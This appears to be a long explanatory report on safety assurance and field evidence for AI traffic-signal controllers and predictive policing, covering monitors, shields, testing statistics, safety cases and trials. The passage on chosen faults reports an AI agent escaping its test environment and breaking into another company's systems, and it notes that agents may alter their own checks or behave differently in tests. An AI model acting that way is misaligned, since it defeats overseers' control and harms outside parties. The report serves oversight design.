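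The guarantee covers only conflicting lights, though, so a program could keep the main road green for an hour without violating it. If an engineer wrongly lists a left turn and the oncoming traffic as compatible, the monitor will allow both. The monitor also checks only the wires, so it can't detect a signal head that faces the wrong drivers. Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base*, a page for residents, warns that crashes and strong winds occasionally turn signal heads this way.

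Flashing red is a safe fallback, a simple operating mode that engineers have tested beforehand. One junction can flash all evening with little harm, but if 300 did so at 5 p.m., ambulances would get stuck in the queues.

A person can sometimes do the monitor's job. FHWA, the federal highway agency, notes that some road agencies rely on a worker who operates a temporary signal by hand and can step in if it malfunctions. That may be enough for one signal, but one person couldn't supervise several hundred this way.

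### Complex controllers with simple backups

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes a general version of this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the system as long as it stays within safe limits. If it gets close to them, a decision module switches to a simple controller that engineers have verified. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes later versions that cover neural networks and groups of controllers that each run their own check. Checking and correcting a system while it operates is called runtime assurance.

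Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, rather than testing a sample. Engineers can do this for small programs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says complete verification remains out of reach for realistic systems with learned components, so it recommends checking them while they run, in addition to tests and partial proofs.

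Control has to switch to the backup early enough for the backup to work. Suppose 12 cars fit between a red light and the railway crossing behind it. The backup turns the light green, but the queue needs 20 seconds to start clearing, and six more cars can arrive in that time, so the backup must take over when six cars are waiting. If it takes over only when 12 cars are waiting, the next few may stop on the track.

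A limit of three cars would be safer still, but it would interrupt the better controller much more often. Engineers can avoid some interruptions by calculating the limit from current conditions, but this takes computing power that small devices may lack. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) proposes doing much of the calculation beforehand. In three test runs, a vehicle stayed within one metre of its path, and the backup took over about once per run, for about a second at most.

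The backup also needs its own sources of information. If both controllers read the same broken detector, both will treat a full road as empty. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that ordinary duplication does not protect against faults that the copies share, which are common in learned components.

Safety at each junction also doesn't ensure that the city as a whole works. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that checks on self-driving cars have mostly dealt with immediate dangers such as collisions, and much less with whether the car can still complete its task. Similarly, every junction in a city could pass its checks while an ambulance fails to reach the hospital.

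### Shields for controllers that learn

Many experimental signal controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher score, for example by shortening queues. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues put a component called a shield between such a program and its surroundings. The shield either gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice.

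A shield has to account for an action's later effects. Suppose a pedestrian crossing may stay closed for at most 90 seconds, and a green for cars takes at least 20 seconds, including the change of lights afterwards. If the crossing has been closed for 75 seconds and the program selects another green for cars, the crossing would stay closed for at least 95 seconds. The shield has to block that choice, even though the limit is still 15 seconds away.

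Traffic signal designs differ in how much they let the program decide. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the program chooses only how long each green lasts, between 15 and 60 seconds, and the order of the greens is fixed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), it chooses among eight pairs of compatible traffic movements, after software has ruled out any pair that American timing rules forbid at that moment. In *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026), it can also make only conflict-free choices, but the traffic simulator enforces the timing and safety rules, so a city would have to enforce them some other way at real intersections. A bug can defeat rules that exist only in software, which is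 a good reason to keep the hardware monitor as well.

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested how well shields and other remedies work when conditions change. They trained controllers in one simulation and moved them to another that stood in for the real street, using ten road networks from five places. In some tests they imposed American rules that forbade about 43% of the possible changes between phases. When a controller without a shield selected a forbidden change, the lights stayed as they were. A shield substituted the controller's highest-ranked legal choice, which reduced delays further for every training method they combined with it.

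When some detectors failed, even the best remedy often left traffic worse than no remedy. Performance fell most when the lights changed 20 to 60 seconds after the controller's decision, but predicting the traffic at the moment of the change recovered most of the loss. A shield can therefore keep the lights legal while the controller still performs badly. The tests did not include pedestrians.

### A proof about queues

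*Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026) proves that its controller keeps queues from growing without limit, whatever the learned part does. The controller is based on max-pressure control, which favours traffic movements with long queues before the junction and short ones after it. It runs two versions of this method at once. One counts cars with road detectors, and the other measures how long drivers have been on the road, using data from connected cars that report their own positions.

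Each version scores the possible phases from 0 to 1. The learned program sets only the weight of each version. Suppose the main road has the longer queue, but drivers on the side road have waited longer. The queue version gives the main road 1 and the side road 0, while the travel-time version does the opposite. If travel time has a weight of 0.3, the main road gets the green with a score of 0.7 to 0.3. If the weight rises to 0.6, the side road gets it.

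Whatever weights the program sets, the winning phase is one that some blend of the two max-pressure rules would choose. Zhu and Tan show that every such blend falls short of a controller that can handle the traffic by no more than a fixed amount in how well it clears congestion. When queues are long enough, this shortfall is too small to stop them from shrinking on average. A badly trained program may therefore waste drivers' time, but it can't make the queues grow forever. The controller must also serve every phase within a maximum time, 180 seconds in the simulations, so no driver on a side road waits indefinitely.

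The proof assumes that the list of compatible phases is correct, that the controller knows what share of drivers turn each way, that average demand is steady, and that some controller could handle that demand with capacity to spare. Al Asif and colleagues note that no controller can keep queues stable when demand exceeds what the network can carry, so the guarantee doesn't cover an evacuation. Like Varaiya's theorem, this one proves only that the average queue is finite, so drivers could still wait an hour to enter the area.

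The evidence that the combined controller works well comes from simulation. On a network of 45 junctions in Qinzhou, China, average delay was 163 seconds under the combined controller, compared with 178 under the travel-time version alone and 193 under the queue version. Zhu and Tan also made the detectors on 30% of lanes miss cars. As the share of missed cars rose from 10% to 50%, delay increased from about 194 to 221 seconds under the queue version, but only from 164 to 168 under the combined controller. Demand varied during these simulations, so the theorem, which assumes steady average demand, doesn't strictly cover them.

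### Conflicting greens and innocent people

The rule against conflicting greens is easy to write exactly. At every moment t, and for every pair of movements i and j in the conflict table:

not (green(i, t) and green(j, t))

The cabinet contains everything needed to check this formula. Engineers can disagree about which pairs belong in the table, but once they have settled on a table, checking whether the lights comply takes no judgement.

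A shield that literally enforced the rule "never stop an innocent person" would have to forbid every stop, because the evidence available at the scene may not establish whether someone is innocent. Suppose someone breaks into a shop at nine o'clock, and ten minutes later the police stop a man who fits the description. There may be no camera footage or database record that shows whether he did it. A court might take a year to decide, and it could be wrong. The law in many countries also lets police stop people on reasonable suspicion, so a lawful stop can involve an innocent person.

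A city can replace the rule with others that software can check. A face match must score above a set threshold, a sergeant must approve the order, and the system must delete the images after 180 days. Engineers could prove that a program never breaks these rules, which would prevent some abuses. But the man outside the shop can be innocent even if the police followed all of them. A program can also confirm that the sergeant pressed the button, but not whether she looked at the picture. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents that change computer infrastructure: a gate can enforce the approval procedure, but whether a change makes sense remains a matter of probability.

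The city has to decide what rate of wrongful stops it will tolerate, which is a political choice. It also has to measure the actual rate, which is harder than it looks.

### Three days without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

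(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the city can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would pass all n trials less than 5% of the time.

A city with 1,000 junctions on 90-second signal cycles runs 960,000 cycles a day. Showing that fewer than one cycle in a million fails would take three million cycles without a failure, or a little over three days.

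That test is quick, but it supports only a weak claim. At one failure per million cycles, the city would still have about one failure a day. To claim fewer than one failure in ten years, it would need thirty years without any. A monitor that engineers can test completely is therefore much more useful than a record without failures.

The calculation also depends on conditions that a city rarely meets. Three days in June will include no blizzard and probably no evacuation. To calculate a bound for emergencies, n must count only emergencies. If the city has rehearsed 20 evacuations without a failure, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/20, or 15%, on the failure rate in evacuations, however many ordinary cycles have gone well.

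Junctions that run the same program can fail together, so a thousand of them don't count as a thousand independent tests. A fault in how the program handles the change to winter time would appear at every junction on the same night. If the same conditions affect every junction each day, three days of testing may be closer to three trials than to three million. Three successes in three trials can't rule out a 63% chance of failure per day.

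Software updates weaken the evidence too. After an update, n goes back to zero unless engineers can show that the change doesn't affect what they tested. A controller that keeps learning on the street changes all the time, so its record always describes a slightly older version. (AI agents bring the further problem that their behaviour in tests may not predict their behaviour in use.)

Unrecorded harm is the greatest difficulty in testing AI for policing. Suppose the police make 3,000 stops after software alerts and no complaint succeeds. The rule of three puts the rate of successful complaints below 0.1%. But if only one wrongful stop in a hundred leads to a successful complaint, up to 10% of the stops could have been wrongful. Nobody knows what fraction of errors is recorded. When the software misses a suspect, that fraction may be close to zero, in which case a perfect record would be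 almost no evidence that such misses are rare.

### Shadow mode and staged release

Before giving a system any power, a city can run it in shadow mode, on live data but with no effect on the street. Engineers could feed a new timing program the same detector readings as the old one for a month and log what it would have done. They would find out whether it crashes when a detector fails, outputs illegal signal changes, or would hold a green light for ten minutes.

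Running a new signal program while the old one still controls the lights wouldn't show how much delay the new program saves. Suppose the new program would have held the main road's green light for ten seconds longer. The queue on the side road would have grown, but the detectors still measure the queue that the old program produced. Once the two programs' decisions differ, the new program receives data about traffic that its own decisions would have changed.

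Shadow mode suits patrol forecasts better. No patrol follows the forecast, so it can't lead to arrests that seem to confirm it, and analysts can compare it with the burglaries that victims later report. The comparison misses unreported burglaries, but a few months in shadow mode would at least show whether the forecast predicts reported burglaries better than last year's burglary map does.

Staged release means giving a system authority over a few places or decisions at a time, and extending it only if the results meet conditions the city wrote down beforehand. The District Department of Transportation in Washington DC did something similar with software that measures how well traffic signals perform. After a year-long pilot at more than 50 junctions, it announced in June 2026 that it would extend the software to more than 1,600. The software only advises engineers, so the expansion does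 not give it more autonomy. In the announcement, the department called the pilot successful but gave no measure of success.

A long pilot at a few junctions is a better test than a short one everywhere. Fifty junctions on 90-second cycles run about 17.5 million cycles in a year, about six times as many as a thousand junctions run in three days. The year-long pilot also covers a winter, the school holidays and both clock changes.

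### Faults that someone chooses

The rule of three assumes that failures happen by chance, but an attacker looks for the one input in a billion that causes a failure and then repeats it. In *Green Lights Forever* (2014), Branden Ghena and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a real signal network with the road agency's permission and found they could take control of the lights. They blamed a general neglect of security rather than any single device. The conflict monitor still prevented conflicting greens, but an attacker could cause congestion by deliberately triggering it, which leaves junctions flashing as a safe fallback.

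Qi Alfred Chen and colleagues found in a 2018 simulation study that false data from a single connected car could cause heavy congestion at signals that relied on such data. Zhu and Tan's controller gives connected cars more weight as they become more common, but their tests of bad detector data cover only cars that the system misses, not fake cars that somebody reports.

The conflict monitor is separate hardware, so a timing program cannot rewire it. An AI agent with software tools, however, may be able to alter the component that checks it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how an agent in an OpenAI test in July 2026 escaped its test environment through an unknown flaw and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A city that uses software to check an agent should run that software where the agent cannot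 access it.

### Safety cases

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The stated use matters, because a case for 50 junctions in ordinary weather doesn't support using the same program in a flood. Part of a case for a learned signal controller might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
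|---|---|---|
| Conflicting greens never last more than a moment | Tests of every forbidden pair on the monitor | A wrong conflict table, or a signal head that the wind has turned |
| Every crossing opens within 90 seconds | Proof that the shield refuses any phase that would run past the limit | A change of lights that takes longer than the proof assumes |
| Queues stay bounded | A theorem like Zhu and Tan's | More traffic than the roads can carry |
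| The monitor still works when the controller fails | Analysis of the power, wiring and clocks that they share | A single power fault that disables both |
| The program behaves sensibly in ordinary use | A month in shadow mode and a year at 50 junctions | A software update |

It is easy to neglect the claim that a controller and its backup fail independently. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that putting the two in separate boxes doesn't prove this. The safety case also has to examine the sensors, processors and communications they share, and show that the switch to the backup happens early enough and that the backup can keep the system safe.

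A safety case can also become a mere paperwork exercise. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) investigated the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people responsible for it assumed the aircraft type was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and they missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The city should therefore pay someone with no stake in the system's approval to look for flaws in the safety case.

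The table would be much harder to fill in for a patrol forecast. The police could show that the program uses only permitted data and never issues an order without approval. But to show that it sends officers to the right places without undue harm to residents, they would need evidence from outside their own records.

### Watching from the roadside

Conditions change after a system goes live, so testing has to continue, and the operator shouldn't be the only one who does it. DeBardeleben argues that the process that proposes an action should not be its sole approver and auditor.

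Washington DC plans to apply this idea to self-driving cars. The city already receives some data from the companies testing them, but officials want more than company reports and residents' anecdotes (Thorpe, 2026, *Washington DC seeks independent view of AV behaviour*). In September 2026 the city chose the company AIWaysion to install roadside sensors at two busy junctions from January 2027. Software will identify the self-driving cars on video and track their movements (Thorpe, 2026, *Washington DC deploys AI to monitor AVs*). The sensors may also record human drivers making the same movements for comparison.

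*District Department of Transportation Seeks Vendor Applicants* (2026) offers a company $50,000 for a pilot of three to six months. The sensors must work without number plates or transponders in the cars, so the city won't need the operators' cooperation to collect data. They must also detect three unambiguous behaviours. DDOT gives right turns as a suitable example and near misses as an unsuitable one. Software can recognise a right turn by its shape, but identifying a near miss requires someone to judge what almost happened.

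The monitoring will be independent of the car companies but less independent of the sensor's maker, AIWaysion. US Ignite's *AIWaysion wins AVO Zone Challenge* (2026) reports that the company grew out of a laboratory at the University of Washington, one of the two universities that will analyse the data. The other, George Washington University, could reduce this conflict of interest by checking the sensors' accuracy.

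Washington requires a person behind the wheel of every test vehicle, ready to take over, according to WTOP News' *As DC weighs robotaxis* (2026). *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reports that on 12 November a committee rejected a bill that would have allowed driverless taxis. The pilot will therefore measure the cars and their human supervisors together.

Stephanie Dock, who manages the city's programme, told Thorpe that the project alone can't establish whether the cars are safer than human drivers. It is far from being able to do so. Using the rule of three, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the American average. Two junctions can provide earlier warnings, such as cars that turn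 too close to pedestrians. San Francisco's transport authority sought $1.7 million for a larger project with the same company in *Establishing a Benchmark Dataset for Autonomous Vehicles Using AI-Driven Smart Infrastructure* (2025).

Outsiders can study traffic with a sensor on a street corner because most of the relevant behaviour happens in public. A sensor there could also count police stops, but it couldn't show which alert led to a stop or whether the suspicion was sound. An independent monitor of police software would therefore need the force's own records of alerts, stops and outcomes.

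## Field trials of adaptive traffic signals and predictive policing

Only a street trial can show whether a signal controller shortens trips, though a proof can show that it will never do certain things. Patrol forecasts need trials even more, because no proof could establish that they prevent crime. The traffic results are mostly good, although the systems' developers did most of the measuring. The evidence on crime is weaker. One trial reported a modest benefit, one found none, and one found a large percentage fall in a very small number of crimes.

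### Surtrac in Pittsburgh

Surtrac, an adaptive system from Carnegie Mellon University, gives each junction its own computer. The computer uses cameras to predict which cars will arrive and when, plans the green time to suit them, and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way. It can revise the plan every second without human approval, within the minimum and maximum green times that the ordinary controller enforces.

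Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013), who developed Surtrac, tested it at nine junctions in the East Liberty district. They drove the 12 busiest routes through the area 13 times under the old timings in March 2012 and 13 times under Surtrac in June. Travel time fell by 26% on average and waiting time by 41%. They also reported a 21% cut in emissions, which they estimated with a fuel model rather than by measuring exhaust.

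The paper gives no error ranges, and most periods of the day had only three runs under each system. Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole gain, because travel times fell by between 18% and 33% in all four periods, even though traffic was about 5% heavier in June. The old timings are a bigger concern, because they didn't coordinate the junctions outside rush hours, and the largest gain came at midday. An ordinary coordinated plan might have delivered part of that gain for much less money.

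Traffic got worse on four of the 12 routes during the morning rush. Three of those routes ran along a ring road that the old plan had apparently favoured.

Carnegie Mellon and three foundations supported the pilot. *Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments* (Barlow, Smith and colleagues, 2014) reports similar gains at nine more junctions, but it came from largely the same team. The US Department of Transportation has since repeated the figure of 40% less waiting, which is based on 26 drives through one neighbourhood.

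### City Brain's 15%

The best-known figure for Hangzhou comes from the system's supplier, Alibaba Cloud. According to its paper *City Brain*, average speed in Xiaoshan district rose by 15% on roads with automated signals, which saved three minutes of travel time. The two figures are consistent if the average trip used to take about 23 minutes. No independent evaluation appears to have tested them.

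Earlier versions of the claim gave a smaller increase in speed. Wang Jian, who chaired Alibaba's technology committee, put it at 11% soon after the first test, in South China Morning Post's *Alibaba Cloud to use artificial intelligence to smooth Hangzhou traffic flow*. BestHub, a technology site and a weak source, gives 3% to 5% on average and 11% only on certain roads. The test began in September 2016, around the time of a G20 summit. The authorities had imposed strict traffic controls for the summit, so the surrounding weeks are a poor guide to normal traffic.

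It is also unclear which roads the 15% figure covers. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* reports a 15.3% rise on roads with 128 controlled junctions. The South China Morning Post, which disclosed that Alibaba owned it, reported 104 controlled lights in Xiaoshan and 24 downtown. These also total 128, so the 15% figure may cover both areas rather than one.

CNN Business (2019) reported that Alibaba credited City Brain with Hangzhou's drop from fifth to 57th in a ranking of China's most congested cities. But Hangzhou also opened metro lines and limited car registrations in the years around the launch, and a city can fall in a ranking because traffic elsewhere gets worse.

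*Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (Li, 2018) describes an ambulance that covered seven kilometres and 21 traffic lights in about 14 minutes instead of nearly 30. This was a single planned run at ten in the morning, and China Daily published the story as an advertorial. The run suggests that the system can clear a path for an ambulance, but it doesn't show how often that works or how long everyone on the cross streets waited.

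A 15% gain is believable, since better-documented trials have found gains of that size, but a city deciding whether to buy the system should still treat the figure as a sales claim.

### Better timings without live control

Cities can get some of the benefit without giving software any authority. Green Light, a Google project, uses trips recorded by Google Maps to suggest new signal timings. CarSifu's *How Google is helping regulate traffic and reduce CO2 emissions at intersections* explains that engineers study the suggestions before deciding whether to use them. The Seattle Department of Transportation (2024) calls Green Light a useful new source of data for adjusting its signals.

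Google's *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* claims a potential for "up to" 30% fewer stops and 10% lower emissions, so the typical junction may gain far less than the best one. Google says in a footnote that the stops figure comes from its own early comparison of traffic before and after changes in 2022 and 2023, and that it modelled the emissions. Popular Science noted in 2023 that Google had published no official numbers, and Google Research's *Green Light* still describes the results as "early numbers".

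*Traffic light optimization with low penetration rate vehicle trajectory data* (Wang, Jerome and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in Birmingham, Michigan, that used location data from a small share of cars to look for badly timed signals among the city's 34. Most of those signals had no detectors. New timings in March 2022 cut delay by up to 20% and stops by up to 30%. Again, these are maximums, and the software had picked out the places with the most room for improvement. The paper's authors include employees of General Motors, which supplied the data, and of the county road agency.

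American cities typically retime conventional traffic signals only every three to five years. Much of the gain from adaptive signals may therefore come from updating old timings, which a city could also do by hiring a consultant.

The largest study in this area is easy to mistake for a field trial. *Big-data empowered traffic signal control could reduce urban carbon emission* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports in its abstract that adaptive signals "reduced peak-hour trip times by 11%" in China's 100 most congested cities, but these reductions were simulated, as *How Big Data Could Reduce Traffic Carbon Emissions* (Critchley, 2025) makes clear.

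### Learned controllers on real streets

Traffic signal controllers that learn do very well in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* reports 46.3% less delay at one junction than with fixed timings, and 34.4% less than with actuated signals, which lengthen or shorten green lights when detectors register cars. These figures imply that actuated signals, which involve no learning, cut delay by 18% compared with fixed timings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* reports smaller gains of 11% to 31% over well-tuned actuated signals. It also reports that a controller trained on one traffic pattern did worse when the pattern changed substantially.

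*FuzzyLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the biggest gains on real streets. Its controller combines reinforcement learning with hand-written rules and a method for repairing noisy sensor data. The researchers tested it for three months at 22 junctions in two Chinese cities and compared the results with a month of timings set by experts.

| Time of day | Cars through, city 1 | Cars through, city 2 | Stops, city 1 | Stops, city 2 |
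|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (3 hours) | +36% | +24% | −46% | −38% |
| Daytime (6 hours) | +22% | +37% | −11% | −4% |
| Other times | +3% | +5% | −48% | −50% |

The results have no error ranges, and the rise in traffic can't all be a gain in efficiency. If the controller had only moved the same cars through sooner, more would have passed at peak hours and fewer later in the day, but the count rose at all times. So more drivers must have come to these junctions. They may have switched from other roads, or the months compared may have had different traffic.

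A fund for provincial state-owned enterprises paid for the work, with help from three companies and the police of Lanzhou and Qingyang. Li and colleagues say that for safety reasons the authorities let them compare the controller only with the existing expert timings. This precaution was sensible, but it leaves open whether a simpler adaptive controller would have done as well.

*Traffic-R1* (2025) had a better design and found a smaller effect. It tested a small language model at ten junctions in the centre of an unnamed Chinese city. For six weeks, the model's timings alternated weekly with manual control by operators. During weekday evening peaks, the average queue was 9.3% shorter under the model than under the operators (31.3 versus 34.5). The longest queue was 4.4% shorter, and staff spent about half an hour a day on the signals instead of two hours.

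Alternating weeks is a good idea because both methods then face much the same weather and season, but it leaves only three weeks for each. Even if the model had no effect, its three weeks would be the best three of the six one time in 20. The paper doesn't give weekly results, so readers can't check whether the model's weeks were the best three. *Traffic-R1* lists a version for a 2026 conference whose abstract claims only "more than 5%", which is probably the safer number.

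The abstract also makes the model sound much more autonomous than it is by saying that it "manages" signals for 55,000 drivers a day. For routine traffic, the model drafts the next day's plan from a forecast, and experts at the traffic authority approve the plan before it takes effect. It can make live changes only during incidents, under supervision. The paper says that safety and regulatory rules made full online control infeasible, and that the study could not examine at scale how often the model's errors made it unstable.

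Other recent studies have used real streets or roadside equipment but measured little of the effect on traffic. In *Towards Intelligent Traffic Signaling in Dhaka City Based on Vehicle Detection* (2025), police officers at a five-way junction directed traffic by hand according to the software's timings. Headlights blinded the cameras, and there was too little traffic for a proper test. *MDRC* (2026) connected a controller designed to cope with faulty sensors to real roadside equipment. A roadside computer checks each recommendation before passing it on, and a commercial signal controller still enforces the limits. The results from that setup cover computation speed and whether the commands were valid, but not journey times.

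### Side streets, crashes and people on foot

Virginia's transport department installed a commercial adaptive system called InSync on 13 main roads, and the department's research arm, not the vendor, evaluated the results. Michael Fontaine, Jiaqi Ma and Jia Hu report in *Evaluation of the Virginia Department of Transportation Adaptive Signal Control Technology Pilot Project* (2015) that traffic on the main roads generally improved, unless it was already flowing well or the road was too full. Delays on side streets typically increased, but total delay still usually fell because many more drivers were on the main roads.

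They also counted crashes, which hardly anyone else has done. Crashes at the junctions fell by 17%, with a standard error of about five percentage points, so the true reduction is probably between 7% and 27%. The fall in crashes that injured or killed someone was too small to distinguish from chance. The department had bought the system, so it had some reason to hope it worked, but it also published the side-street losses.

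The results of Surtrac's pilot cover some turns and side routes but not crashes. The Hangzhou and Green Light claims are about vehicles' speeds, stops and emissions. *FuzzyLight* guaranteed pedestrians and cyclists a minimum green time, and the junctions in *Traffic-R1* had a compulsory pedestrian phase at rush hour, but neither paper reports how long people waited to cross. After the Surtrac pilot, Smith and colleagues said they were still working on improvements, including responding faster to pedestrians and detecting buses and giving them priority.

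Trials that measure only vehicle delay can overstate the benefit of adaptive signals. Suppose a new plan saves 1,000 drivers six seconds each and makes 300 pedestrians wait another 20 seconds each. The trial would record 100 minutes saved, but the pedestrians would lose the same amount of time, so there would be no net gain. A full bus makes the error larger, because a vehicle count gives 50 passengers the same weight as one driver.

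### When drivers change their routes

A gain measured in the first month may not last. Suppose a main road and a back road both take 20 minutes, and new signals cut the main road to 15. Drivers switch to the main road until both take, say, 18 minutes. A test in the first month would measure a 25% gain on the main road and a test a year later 10%, although drivers on the back road would also have gained two minutes. If the faster trip also draws people from buses into cars, the gain shrinks further. Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found a similar effect with new motorways in American cities, where driving grew roughly in proportion to the length of road (*The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, 2011).

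Better signals add capacity more cheaply than motorways do and may well attract less traffic, but the trials can't show whether they attract less. Surtrac began continuous operation in June 2012, and its developers did all their "after" drives that same month. *Traffic-R1* switched between two methods every week, so drivers had no time to adapt to either. The extra cars in *FuzzyLight* are consistent with drivers having switched roads. A city could test this at very little cost by repeating the same drives after a year, including on the roads just outside the area.

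### Los Angeles: software against analysts

Police trials have the same problem of who does the measuring, and they also depend on officers going where the forecast sends them. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), George Mohler and colleagues tested the algorithm behind PredPol in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers were randomly assigned a map of 20 small squares chosen by either the algorithm or a crime analyst. The maps looked the same, so officers didn't know which kind they had. Commanders asked them to patrol the squares whenever they weren't answering calls.

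In Los Angeles and in a parallel comparison in Kent, England, the squares where the algorithm predicted crime contained between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the squares the analysts chose. The paper estimates that patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by 7.4% at average levels of patrol time, or about four crimes a week in each division. Patrols using the analysts' maps had no statistically significant effect.

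The 7.4% estimate is less solid than the word "randomised" suggests, because it depends on how long officers spent in the squares, and only the choice of map was randomised. Officers have more time to patrol on days with fewer calls, so low crime can lead to more patrolling instead of the other way round. The software's effect was statistically significant and the analysts' was not, but this doesn't show that the software did better, since the two effects could be fairly close. Several of the authors also had a financial stake in PredPol.

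Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler used the same experiment to look for racial bias in arrests. The share of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between days when police used the algorithm's predictions and days when they used the analysts'. This is evidence that the software made arrests no more unequal than the practice it replaced, at least over a few months. It doesn't show that the arrests were fair, because the analysts' maps may have had the same bias. It is also a weak test for runaway feedback, because the two methods alternated in the same divisions and their records were combined.

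### Shreveport and Philadelphia: what officers did with the forecasts

In *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood of the research institute RAND found no significant effect of predictive policing on property crime. For the seven-month trial, held in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012, six police districts were randomly assigned to two groups. Three districts used monthly crime forecasts for blocks about 400 feet across, and three similar districts kept using their usual maps of recent crime. The US National Institute of Justice funded the work.

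With only three pairs of districts, any effect would have been hard to find. Even if the forecasts were useless, the forecast district would come out ahead in all three pairs one time in eight. A more basic problem was that commanders never held the planned monthly meetings to decide how to respond to the forecasts. Districts used the maps in different ways and to different degrees. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether acting on forecasts would prevent crime, though the trial showed a good deal about how hard it is to get a police department to act on them.

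Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues dealt with this in *The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (2021), also funded by the National Institute of Justice, by including the police response in the randomisation. They divided 20 districts into four groups. In the first group, officers heard at the start of their shift where the software, HunchLab, predicted crime. Districts in the second group sent a marked police car to stay in the forecast areas, those in the third sent an unmarked car, and those in the fourth carried on as usual. For each shift, the software picked three squares in every district, each 500 feet across. It forecast property crime for the first three months and violent crime for the next three.

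Neither telling officers about the forecasts nor using unmarked cars made a meaningful difference. With marked cars, property crime in the squares was 31% lower than expected and seemed to stay low for the following eight hours, but the result was not statistically significant because there were so few crimes in such small areas. In an average district, the reduction was about three crimes over three months, for more than 700 hours of patrol if the car spent eight hours a day there. The violent-crime results were mixed and based on even smaller numbers.

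The Philadelphia trial also did not test whether HunchLab chose better places than a person with a map would have. The comparison districts had forecast squares too, but nobody sent a car to them, so the trial measured the effect of sending a car. There was already good evidence that visible patrols deter crime. *Hot Spots Policing of Small Geographic Areas Effects on Crime* (2019), by Anthony Braga and colleagues, reviewed 78 tests of extra policing in small high-crime areas, and 62 of them reported notable reductions. Most of those areas were identified from ordinary crime records.

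The results differ partly because the experiments tested different things. The Los Angeles experiment compared two ways of choosing places to patrol, and officers would patrol the chosen places either way. The Shreveport experiment compared districts that had forecasts with districts that had maps, and found that forecasts did not reliably change what officers did. On the most sceptical reading of all three experiments, patrols work and the software adds little. The evidence doesn't quite prove this, since the Los Angeles forecasts were more accurate, but no trial has shown that the extra accuracy prevents much crime.

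Evidence that software helps to solve crimes is somewhat better. *Crime Is Terribly Revealing* (Giovanni Mastrobuoni, 2020) compares two police forces in Milan that swap areas of the city on a fixed rotation. Only one had software that looked for patterns in robberies of businesses. That force solved a larger share of them, apparently because robbers who strike repeatedly are predictable. Victims also usually report shop robberies.

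### Chicago's list of people

Forecasts about people are harder to test, since a city can't easily hide a list from half its police. The list that led a Chicago police commander to visit Robert McDaniel in 2013 ranked residents by their risk of involvement in gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood studied it in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), again with National Institute of Justice funding. There was no randomisation, so they compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who weren't, and examined the citywide trend in homicides.

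People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide than the comparison group, and the city's homicide trend showed no effect either. But those on the list were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Detectives may have used the list as a source of suspects, or the matching may not have accounted for something the police knew about these people. The study can't fully separate the two explanations, but neither would mean that the list protected anyone. Police commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names.

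Chicago had 405 homicide victims in about a year, and three of them were among the 426 people on the list. That is a homicide rate of about 0.7%, compared with about 0.015% for the whole city of 2.7 million. People on the list were therefore killed at roughly 47 times the average rate, though an estimate based on three deaths has a wide margin of error. Even if the police had protected everyone on the list perfectly, the number of homicides would have fallen by less than 1%.

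### What became of the products

Most of these trials have ended. Chicago dropped its list in 2019, and Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing its budget in the pandemic. PredPol's maker renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023, when some of its staff and patents went to SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors. SoundThinking, then called ShotSpotter, had bought HunchLab in 2018 and developed it into a tool for directing patrols.

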